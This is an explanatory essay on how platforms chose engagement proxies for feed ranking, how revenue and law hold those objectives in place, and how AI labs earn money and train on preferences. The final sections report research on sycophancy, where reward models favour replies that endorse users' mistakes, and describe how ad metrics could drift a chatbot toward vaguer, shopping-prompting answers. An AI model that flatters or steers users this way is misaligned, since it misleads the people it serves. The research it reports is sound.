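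Another proposal did involve a tradeoff. Facebook was boosting posts that its models predicted would be reshared in long chains, and its researchers had found that removing the boost would reduce misinformation. The company removed it for posts about politics and health. But according to a 2020 internal memo described by the Journal, Zuckerberg would not extend the change to other posts if it meant a material loss of MSI. By then MSI had become a metric that other changes were not supposed to reduce, as watch time had at YouTube.

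In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts, which it calls "civic" content, but it still used these predictions for most other posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that two other platforms at their workshop had also changed how they ranked political and health content. Iyer said in 2024 that engagement remained the dominant part of ranking, although companies had added some quality signals.

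Facebook later reversed part of the change. In January 2025, Meta announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that it would treat civic posts from the people and pages a user follows more like any other content, and rank them using signals such as likes and views. Facebook also still uses the MSI idea to rank other posts. Meta's public list of the predictions behind Facebook's feed groups them by how much they are used. The most-used group includes the chance that a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post, which Meta defines as some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing and spending time on it. That group also includes how many further comments a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it. The chance that the user will find the post "worth your time" is in the next most-used group.

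### Whether users want what the ranking shows them

Many users may enjoy a good argument, so Facebook's trouble with comments doesn't prove that engagement is a bad guide to what people want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested how well engagement reflects what people want in a study of 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and hid them until the survey began. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each person both sets in random order and asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

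Overall, people rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher. This roughly means that someone comparing one random tweet from each feed would prefer the ranked one about 52% of the time. The advantage was small even though Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site.

For political tweets, people preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that the ranking selected expressed more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side, and they left people with a lower opinion of that side. These differences can't come only from users' choice of accounts, because the chronological feed already reflected that choice.

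Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's feed. The drop in partisanship came mostly from removing tweets by the other side, so ranking by stated preferences could reinforce what readers already believe. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without adding more posts from the reader's own side.

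This experiment had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, whereas a platform could choose from thousands. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The results show a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want, but not how people would behave after months with a feed based on their answers.

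A newer study links the gap to the weight given to replies. In autumn 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking was more likely to promote. The mismatch was larger for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans, for whom a repeat of the study found a slight match.

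The posts people liked or reposted tended to fit their values. The posts they replied to fit much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People seem to reply partly to object. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, close to the 30-to-1 ratio Facebook had used for significant comments. If someone replies to a post because they dislike it, a system with such weights will probably show them more posts like it, and they may reply again.

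Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a possible explanation that still needs a direct test. Their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people over 24 hours. But the finding suggests that a company could improve its ranking without running surveys, by lowering the weight on replies.

### New surveys, judged by return visits

Platforms have meanwhile made more use of surveys. When Cunningham and colleagues held their workshop, five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual items. Some had found that predicted survey answers were associated with long-term retention, but the association depended on how the questions were worded and how retention was measured. The organisers knew of no clear public evidence for it, though Meta has since published two studies that provide some.

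*Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compares three questions about short videos. The researchers collected about 200,000 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

| Measure | Question | Accuracy in predicting next-day return |
|---|---|---|
| No survey | None | 78.0% |
| Worth your time | Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| Interest matching | To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
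| Retentive relevance | How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | **83.0%** |

The model in the first row already used a good deal of data about each user, including 28 days of past behaviour. Answers to the new question significantly improved its predictions, while answers to "worth your time" and the question about interests did not. The new question also helped with people who had left few other signals of what they liked.

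Meta then trained a model to predict answers to the new question. The ranking system raised a video's score if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76, lowered it if the chance was below 0.38, and otherwise left it unchanged. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026%, so the true gain may have been close to zero. But reports of bad content fell by about 1.4%, and use of the "not interested" button fell by 2.6%.

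These results are good news for users, who had less to complain about. But it isn't surprising that a question about returning predicts returning better than a question about value does. Maya might say that the guide to insulation grants was completely worth her time, but that she is very unlikely to come back for more posts like it, because she only needs to insulate her loft once. A feed trained on her first answer would promote the guide, while one trained on her second might demote it.

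The new question could also reward content that keeps people wanting more, because someone who stays up too late watching videos every night may know they will be back tomorrow. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day visits and a two-week test don't show that users benefit over a longer period.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses surveys about people's interests to rank Reels, its short videos. When the company's earlier rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this precision to 63.2%. The model's prediction is now one input to the ranking score and gives videos a modest boost or a demotion.

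In tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and Meta reports that every deployed use of the model also improved its main retention metric. Using the surveys made the feed better by users' own account, but Meta did not have to give up engagement or retention to do it.

The Reels results also raise a doubt about how Bakhshi and colleagues compared their questions. In their data, answers about interests barely helped predict who would return the next day. Yet ranking Reels by predicted interest increased retention. Both findings can be true because what best predicts who returns may not be what brings people back. Habit might almost entirely determine whether someone opens an app tomorrow, while better videos still add a few visits across millions of people. Ranking by "worth your time" might also add visits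 in an experiment, so the question's failure to predict next-day visits is a weak reason to drop it.

### Which objectives moved

The changes at YouTube and Facebook reached different levels, from the ranking formula up to the company goal.

| Change | What moved | What stayed put |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2012: clicks to watch time | All four levels | The advertising business that the goals served |
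| YouTube, from 2016: predicted satisfaction | Ranking formula, and later some company metrics | The billion-hours company goal, until YouTube reached it |
| Facebook, 2018: MSI | Ranking formula, launch metric and team goals | Company goals for daily users and revenue |
| Facebook, 2018–2020: lower weights on reactions | Ranking formula | MSI as a launch metric and team goal |
| Facebook, 2021: no weight on comments and shares | Ranking formula, for civic posts only | All three higher levels |
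| Meta, 2025–2026: interest and return surveys | Ranking formula | Retention as the test of success |

The launch metric in the 2012 YouTube entry is partly inferred. Goodrow's rule to increase watch time, "all other things being equal", reads like a rule for launch decisions, and YouTube used its main metrics for most technical decisions.

The two changes that went beyond the ranking formula from the start both had strong support from senior executives. Goodrow spent six months persuading YouTube's leaders, and Zuckerberg set Facebook's new goal, meaningful social interactions (MSI), himself. That support let teams launch changes that would have failed under the old metrics, but it also made the new metrics hard to change. Four years of YouTube's company targets depended on watch time, and Facebook's researchers had to argue for each correction to MSI by showing how little it would reduce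 MSI.

Changes to the ranking formula needed less agreement and were easier to undo. Facebook adjusted the weight of the angry reaction several times in three years, and Meta largely restored the ranking of civic posts with one announcement.

Both large changes also fitted the companies' commercial interests as their leaders understood them. Watch time brought in more advertising than clicks did, and conversations between friends seemed likely to keep people on Facebook. Each company accepted a loss in one kind of engagement because it expected another kind to be worth more. That takes some courage when views drop by a fifth in a day, but neither company was accepting a permanent loss for the sake of users.

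The newer surveys come closer to asking users what they value. Measurement is no longer much of an obstacle to using them, since Meta can collect some answers, predict the rest, and use the predictions to rank content for everyone. But Meta still judges the results by retention. If ranking by a survey question helped people find what they needed and then leave, it would do badly on retention, however much they appreciated it.

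## How far does revenue hold an objective in place, and can law loosen it?

Meta may judge its surveys by return visits because those visits bring in money, or because they are easy to count. Other cases better distinguish these explanations. Facebook once had a better signal, but using it reduced visits. Google found that a better measurement was also more profitable, and some organisations with no advertisers have kept crude proxies for years.

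### Facebook's "good for the world" tests

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes what the company did with the answers, drawing on an internal summary and interviews with employees. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict that rating for other posts, then tested a feed that demoted the posts predicted to get the worst ratings.

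People in the test saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. Facebook calls each opening a session, and its executives watch the number closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. The second version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it.

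Facebook had a survey, a model that predicted the answers, and a test showing that the model worked, so measurement was not the main obstacle. The team gave up some of the benefit to avoid losing visits. Suppose the first version cut views of bad posts by 10% and sessions by 0.1%, while the second cut views of bad posts by 4% and left sessions unchanged. Choosing the second means valuing that 0.1% of sessions more than a further six-point cut in views of bad posts. The published account doesn't include the real figures, so outsiders can't work out how much Facebook valued visits relative to reducing views of bad posts.

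A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that no change to the feed is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". His wording allows for time spent to be one reason among several. He also said that the employees who spoke to the reporters had no power over such decisions.

Facebook could also have defended its choice by arguing that people found the feed less useful. Bing treats sessions per user as a sign that its search engine is useful, and people may have come back to Facebook less because they missed posts they enjoyed, even posts they thought were bad for everyone else. But Facebook could have tested that explanation by surveying people about whether the feed was worth their time. Early losses from changes to content quality also sometimes reverse, as YouTube's did after three months.

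Facebook accepted a stronger change in an emergency. After the 2020 presidential election, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the company's quality scores for news publishers, which made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep what they called the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the company had always meant the change to be temporary.

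Fear of a political backlash may have stopped other proposals. Employees told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed a tool for notifying people who had interacted with false news, because most of the notifications would have gone to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Rosen disputed this and said the tool had worked less well than hoped. If the employees are right, a company can reject a better signal for a reason that has little to do with measurement or revenue.

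### When fewer adverts were more profitable

Google faced a similar choice about search adverts and adopted the better measurement. People who keep seeing poor adverts learn to ignore adverts in general, which Google calls "ads blindness". A short test of a page with more adverts records the extra revenue but little of the revenue lost later, because people haven't yet changed their habits.

Running the test for longer isn't enough to reveal the habit. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the direct effect of a new set of adverts also drifts over several months, with the season and other changes to the site. This drift can be larger than the learned effect, so Google added a second comparison.

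One group of users sees the new adverts every day for months. Each day, Google also shows the new adverts, for that day only, to a fresh random group of people who normally see the old ones. Both groups see the same adverts that day, so if the long-exposed group clicks less, the reason must be what it saw on earlier days. Google can check this at the end of the study by showing everyone the same adverts and seeing whether the groups still behave differently.

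The researchers also split revenue into parts, in an equation quoted by Gwern (2017), in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{tasks}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{task}} \times \frac{\text{ads}}{\text{query}} \times \frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{ad}} \times \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{click}}$$

A task is something the user wants to find out, which may take several queries. Showing more adverts raises the fourth term immediately and may slowly lower the fifth. Suppose a search engine handles 20 million queries a month, shows two adverts with each, and earns $0.50 a click. It then removes the weaker advert from every page.

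| | Ads per query | Clicks per ad | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 2 | 3.0% | $600,000 |
| Just after the cut | 1 | 5.0% | $500,000 |
| After users learn that the adverts are better | 1 | 6.2% | $620,000 |

Revenue falls by less than half at first because the remaining advert was already getting most of the clicks. A two-week test would still have shown a loss of about 17%, leading the company to reject a change that eventually makes money.

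Google acted on its measurements in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which adverts appear, giving more weight to whether people are satisfied after clicking. It later cut the number of adverts on mobile search by about half over two years. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) conclude that websites in general could show fewer adverts without hurting their business in the long run, and might even help it. They also used their findings to build a model that predicts learned effects from short tests, so that Google could use it in ordinary launch decisions.

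Google hasn't published how much revenue rose. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, tried to infer the effect on users. If Google halved the adverts and clicks per advert rose by only 18%, people would have to make about 69% more queries to keep revenue level. But the 18% comes from a graph of one launch, and the halving took several launches. The price of a click may also have changed, so the calculation is weak evidence of how much the adverts had been putting people off.

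These studies support the measurement explanation, because Google changed its product once it could see a cost that short tests had missed. They don't show a company giving up money for its users. Google measured learned changes in people's willingness to click on adverts, and an annoyance that never reduced clicks or searches would not have counted.

### When more adverts were more profitable

A newer experiment shows that measuring the long-run cost doesn't always favour the user. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) studied an Android app store in Asia with about 40 million monthly users. For 66 days, the store showed each of more than five million people a fixed number of adverts per page of search results, from one (the normal number until then) to six.

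Showing six adverts instead of one raised revenue per user by 43%. People installed up to 5% fewer apps, made up to 3% more searches and used the store up to 2.2% less each day. The extra searches suggest people had to work harder to find what they wanted. Among people who saw at least four adverts per search, use of the store was also declining over time, so the eventual loss may be larger. But if revenue falls in proportion to use, daily use would have to fall by about another 30% to cancel the gain in revenue. The store has over 70% of its market, which probably makes it harder for unhappy users to leave.

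The researchers then built a system that chose the number of adverts separately for each search. On searches where adverts rarely led to an install, extra adverts brought in no more money, so the system usually showed few. It earned as much revenue as always showing five adverts, with about 3% more installs. Better measurement removed some harm that brought in no extra revenue, but the system still showed an average of 3.1 adverts per search, about three times as many as before.

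Users' tolerance of adverts makes such decisions easier for a company. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension. For some users it hid 82% of the adverts, and their time on Facebook rose by only 6%. If Facebook removed those adverts itself, it would lose a great deal of revenue and gain little extra use. The study also found that replacing targeted adverts with untargeted ones reduced long-run engagement, so some users evidently value relevant adverts.

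Google has also faced pressure to meet short-term revenue targets. In February 2019, two of its advertising executives declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was behind forecast. Their email, *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), lists weak growth in the number of searches as one of the causes. The emergency was to end only after revenue had met its forecast for at least a week and the team was on track with its planned launches.

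Ben Gomes, then Google's head of search, objected that his team was "getting too close to the money", according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). He thought it was good to aim for more searches and more users, but worried that growth was all the company was thinking about. His worry also had a technical basis, because searches can go up when results are bad, as the bug at Bing showed. The emails, which became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, are good evidence of pressure on the search team, but they don't establish that Google made its results worse.

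### Proxies in organisations without advertisers

Public broadcasters can also rely on clicks, so advertising isn't the whole explanation. The BBC gets most of its income from a licence fee paid by British households, and its charter gives it a mission to inform, educate and entertain. But when its engineers built their own recommender for the audio app BBC Sounds, they reported its success largely as a rise in interactions with the recommended programmes, especially among people under 35.

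The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied public broadcasters' recommenders in a 2022 report, *Inform, educate, entertain… and recommend?* Broadcasters wanted to promote values such as diversity and shared public knowledge, but they struggled to measure them and relied on engagement to judge whether a recommender worked. Editors still chose much of what people saw, which reduced the proxy's influence but did not replace it.

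Broadcasters funded by a licence fee have their own reasons to want large audiences, because politicians set the fee and a broadcaster that few people use has trouble defending it. The BBC's case therefore counts against the claim that advertising causes the problem, but not against the wider claim that institutions favour numbers that help them survive.

Machine translation research is a cleaner example, because academics don't earn anything when a score goes up, at least directly. In 2002, Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, which scores a machine's translation by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human one:

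$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of single words in the machine's translation that also appear in the human version, $p_2$ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to $p_4$. $B$ lowers the score if the machine's translation is too short.

Suppose the human translation is "The doctor arrived immediately". A machine that writes "The physician came at once" gets the meaning right but matches only one word in five and no pairs of adjacent words. "The doctor never arrived immediately" gets the meaning wrong but matches four words in five and two pairs in four. BLEU was designed for long texts, where some of these errors average out. The metric let researchers test a new idea in seconds instead of paying people to read translations.

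Researchers knew BLEU's faults early. In 2006, Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn showed that a system human judges ranked first in one evaluation came only sixth by BLEU. Yet when Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino reviewed 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020, they found that almost 99% used BLEU and about 74% used no other automatic measure. Researchers proposed more than a hundred alternatives in that decade.

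BLEU lasted as a proxy because everyone used it. Researchers who stopped using it on their own would have been unable to compare their results with earlier papers, and reviewers expected to see it. Researchers also had a career incentive to keep using it, since they needed to publish, but nobody was selling anyone's attention.

Comparisons with human judgements eventually weakened BLEU's hold. The annual Conference on Machine Translation collected human judgements of many systems and ran a contest for the automatic measures that agreed with them best. Newer measures such as COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, kept beating BLEU. In 2021, Tom Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft compared the measures with human judgements of more than 4,000 systems and concluded that relying on BLEU had led to bad decisions about which systems to release. The paper reporting the contest's 2022 results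 had "Stop Using BLEU" in its title. COMET is now a standard measure, though many papers still report BLEU beside it.

Replacing BLEU took about twenty years, in a field that had no advertising revenue to protect and could check its proxy against human judges. Feed companies have no equivalent contest. Each keeps its survey answers and experiments to itself, and there is no shared dataset for testing which ranking signals best predict what users value later.

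### How AI labs earn money

AI labs are choosing their sources of revenue while their products are still new. OpenAI lists four: consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, fees developers pay for each use of its models, and advertising. Each rewards something different, and any of them could reward a change that doesn't help the user.

| Source | When revenue rises | A harmful way to raise it |
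|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | More people subscribe and fewer cancel | Make users attached to the chatbot |
| Business products | Employers buy access for more staff | Impress managers more than the people doing the work |
| Fees for each use | Customers' software processes more text | Write longer replies than necessary |
| Advertising | Users click on more adverts or buy more | Prolong conversations about shopping |

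A flat subscription gives a lab less reason to prolong conversations than a feed gives its operator to prolong scrolling. Every reply uses computing power, but a subscriber who asks twice as many questions pays the same. The most profitable subscriber uses the product a little and never cancels. The lab therefore benefits from retention, which can come from usefulness or attachment.

Most users don't subscribe, though. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from early 2026, cites a reported 35 million subscribers to OpenAI's Plus and Pro plans out of 800 million weekly users, or about 4%. The rest cost money to serve, and a lab can recover that money by turning them into subscribers or showing them adverts.

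In December 2025, OpenAI put off its plan to show adverts so that it could work on ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would show them, arguing that they would help keep free and cheap access available (Fortune, 2026). The first adverts appeared in the United States in February, on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan.

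OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the company's ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so that is at most about a dollar per user per year, too little to influence the product much. But EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* gives the company's goals for ad revenue as $2.5 billion by the end of 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The 2030 goal is about half of the $200 billion in revenue that OpenAI would need that year to become profitable, according to internal forecasts that Search Engine Land describes.

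OpenAI also introduced payment per click in April, and by August most campaigns paid for clicks or aimed at a result such as a sale. Advertisers who pay this way want users to act on an advert, not just give it their attention. Google's revenue equation still applies with small changes: revenue is the number of users, times conversations per user, times adverts per conversation, times clicks per advert, times the price of a click. Every term is easy to measure, but none of them measures whether the user got good advice.

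OpenAI's public commitments address some of this. Adverts "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). They are labelled and appear apart from the answer. OpenAI said that during the test it would not show them to people it believed were under 18, or near topics such as health and politics. Free users can turn adverts off if they accept fewer daily messages. PPC Land quotes the company as saying that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and will put users' trust and experience above revenue.

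The technical design partly supports the promise about answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes an advert system that runs separately from the one that writes replies. A language model reads the conversation and picks out possible adverts, and a delay in that system doesn't hold up the answer. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the model interprets what the user wants over several turns before an auction takes place.

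Advertising can still influence a chatbot through launch decisions, even when the two run on separate systems. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT. One gives a complete answer about running shoes, and the other gives a slightly vaguer answer that leads more people to click on an advert for shoes. No advert has influenced any individual answer. But if advertising revenue were one of the launch metrics, the vaguer version would have an advantage, and over many tests the chatbot could drift towards answers that leave people wanting to shop. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to keep advertising revenue out of decisions about the model, and outsiders would need some way to check.

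The promise about time spent has a similar gap, because it doesn't mention return visits, which OpenAI tracks. In March 2026, about six weeks after the adverts began, OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that few people dismissed the adverts. These results are encouraging but early, since the effect of adverts in the Pandora experiment took more than a year to level off. Sigerson and colleagues also cite Google's finding that learned effects on mobile were still growing after many weeks.

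Other companies have chosen differently. Anthropic, which relies on subscriptions and sales to businesses, said in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of adverts, partly because advertising would give it a reason to maximise engagement. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to personalise adverts and posts on its other apps, so the chatbot can make money without showing adverts itself. A lab without adverts still has to keep its subscribers, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) mentions cancellations as a continuing problem even for the largest lab.

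### What European law can reach

A law could make an engagement objective less profitable, or forbid it. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, comes closest to doing either for feeds. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count for more than others. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a user's personal data. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court found that Meta had made this option too hard to keep because its apps repeatedly returned users to the profiled feed, and ordered Meta to make the choice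 last.

Neither article specifies what a company should maximise. A feed that ranked posts by total comments would satisfy Article 38 because it would be the same for everyone, but it would still reward arguments. The usual alternative, a chronological feed, isn't clearly better, since Facebook's 2020 test of one raised the share of views going to untrustworthy content. Few people use any ranking control, so an optional feed leaves the objective in place for nearly everyone.

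Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring the largest platforms to assess whether their services, including their recommenders, create serious risks to people's physical and mental well-being, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The listed steps include testing and adapting the recommender, so a regulator could use these articles to challenge an objective directly.

The Commission has moved in that direction in two cases against TikTok. In 2024 it investigated TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift cards. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU and made a binding commitment not to bring it back. The withdrawal removed an unusually direct reward for engagement but did not change how TikTok ranked videos.

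In the second case, the Commission reached the preliminary view in February 2026 that the design of TikTok's main app breaks the law, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok might have to switch off infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. The company can reply or offer changes before any final decision.

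The Commission faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok already has these engagement numbers. The case treats certain kinds of heavy use as evidence of harm, which avoids some of the difficulty of measuring well-being but doesn't settle what a better recommender should aim for.

The Commission's clearest statement about objectives applies only to children. In its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, it advises platforms to give more weight to what children say they want to see than to what they click on or watch. This is close to the change in the ranking formula that would move the insulation guide up Maya's feed. But the guidelines aren't binding like the act, and a company can try to comply with it in some other way.

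### American laws on feeds and companion chatbots

American states have focused on children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Senate Bill 976, both from 2024, bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent and restrict notifications at night. New York's law takes effect only after the state's attorney general finishes the detailed rules. From January 2027, California's law requires companies to make a reasonable effort to establish users' ages.

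Both laws define an addictive feed by the data it uses. California's law covers feeds that select or order posts based on information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions for things like searches and accounts the user has chosen to follow. Its definition doesn't mention engagement. A platform that ranked a teenager's feed by predicted "worth my time" answers would need a parent's consent, because the predictions depend on personal data. It wouldn't need consent to show the same teenager the most-commented posts in the country.

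Legislators had a practical reason to write the laws this way, since a court can more easily check whether a feed uses personal data than decide whether hundreds of weighted terms add up to "maximising engagement". But a company therefore gets no legal credit for adopting a better objective, at least for minors.

The US Constitution also limits what legislators can do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that choosing and arranging posts according to a platform's own standards is protected speech. It did not decide whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A law aimed at feeds ranked only by engagement might therefore survive more easily than one aimed at feeds that also use many measures of quality. In September 2025, a federal appeals court allowed most of California's law to stand at an early stage of a challenge by NetChoice, a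 trade group for technology companies, but blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes.

New York and California have laws specifically for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

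An earlier draft of the California bill would have constrained the objective by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that clause before they passed the bill. The remaining provisions change the interface around the conversation, and a company can comply with them without changing how it trains the model.

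Washington State went further in 2026, passing a law that takes effect in January 2027. It requires chatbot operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, such as prompting a child to come back for companionship. A lab whose training rewarded that behaviour would probably have to change the training or filter the replies. It could keep the same training for adult users.

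### Juries and the price of engagement

Lawsuits can make an objective expensive without describing a better one. American law protects platforms from most claims about what their users post, so people who sue them have begun to argue that the product's design caused the harm. In the first of these cases to reach a jury, a young woman in Los Angeles argued that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

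In March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, including $4.2 million from Meta. Both companies said they would appeal. In the same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe its apps were for children. That case was more about sexual exploitation and the company's public statements than about the aims of its ranking.

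Meta had revenue of about $201 billion in 2025, so it took in $4.2 million about every 11 minutes. One such verdict gives it no financial reason to change its feed. But the Los Angeles trial was a test case for well over a thousand similar claims. If a thousand of them led to the same award, Meta's share would be $4.2 billion, or about 2% of a year's revenue. A change that reduced both engagement and the risk of such claims could then look worthwhile.

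Whether the companies change their objectives in response depends on what they think juries will punish. The features at issue in Los Angeles were mostly parts of the interface, so a company could limit autoplay for teenagers, add warnings and still rank videos by predicted watch time.

Lawsuits can also discourage companies from measuring well-being. Lawyers in these cases relied on the companies' own research into how their products affected young people. A company that never asks its users about well-being has fewer such documents to hand over, so the threat of a verdict gives it a reason not to ask. In Europe, the Digital Services Act makes it harder to avoid such research by requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks every year, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

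## Why do AI labs still train on human preferences and automatic tests?

Laws on chatbots have so far changed the reminders and warnings around a conversation more than the scores labs use in training. Those scores still come mainly from people who choose between replies and from programs that check answers. The scores, and any faults in them, now shape models more because labs put far more computing power into training on them. According to an estimate cited in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

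### What comparisons buy, and what they cost

Labs use a rater's choice between two replies as a proxy for whether a reply was good for the person who asked. They can collect these choices even for tasks with no answer key, such as writing a condolence letter or planning a difficult conversation.

Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2022 how much human preferences could improve a language model. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked replies, and the team used their work to train versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. Raters preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training used less than 2% as much computing power as pretraining.

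The computing was cheap, but paying people to compare replies is expensive. In Lambert's account, a small contract with a data company costs about $500,000 and delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. The lab throws away much of the early data because its quality is poor, and it may have to book experts in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. It also can't buy one large set and reuse it for years, because comparisons work best when the replies come from the model it is training or a closely related one.

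Even paid raters often disagree. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge pairs of replies against a checklist of what the user had wanted, and two people gave the same verdict only 63% of the time. The researchers also point out that annotators' preferences can differ from those of real users. For example, a contractor may choose between two plans for a difficult conversation without ever having to use one.

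### Longer and more agreeable replies

Raters also reward features that nobody asked them to reward, such as sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public preference data. They had a language model label features of the replies, such as whether a reply was well written or matched the user's beliefs, then tested which features predicted the reply that raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of a reply being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

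Raters who favour agreement slightly more than half the time could produce a chatbot that agrees almost always. Suppose two replies are equally good and raters choose the one that agrees with the user 56% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24. The reward model will add that bonus to every agreeable reply, and reinforcement learning can then raise the chatbot's score by making it agree whenever a user expresses an opinion.

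Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early version of Anthropic's chatbot, on common misconceptions. It scored a well-written reply that endorsed the user's mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included a helpful explanation usually scored above the flattering reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering reply still scored higher nearly half the time. Preference data can't be the only cause of sycophancy, because the models were already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

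Length is a similar problem. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal, Tanya Goyal and colleagues trained a model with a reward based only on reply length. This reproduced most of the improvement they had measured with an ordinary reward model. Labs can correct for length fairly easily because a computer can count words, but correcting for agreement with users is harder because users are often right.

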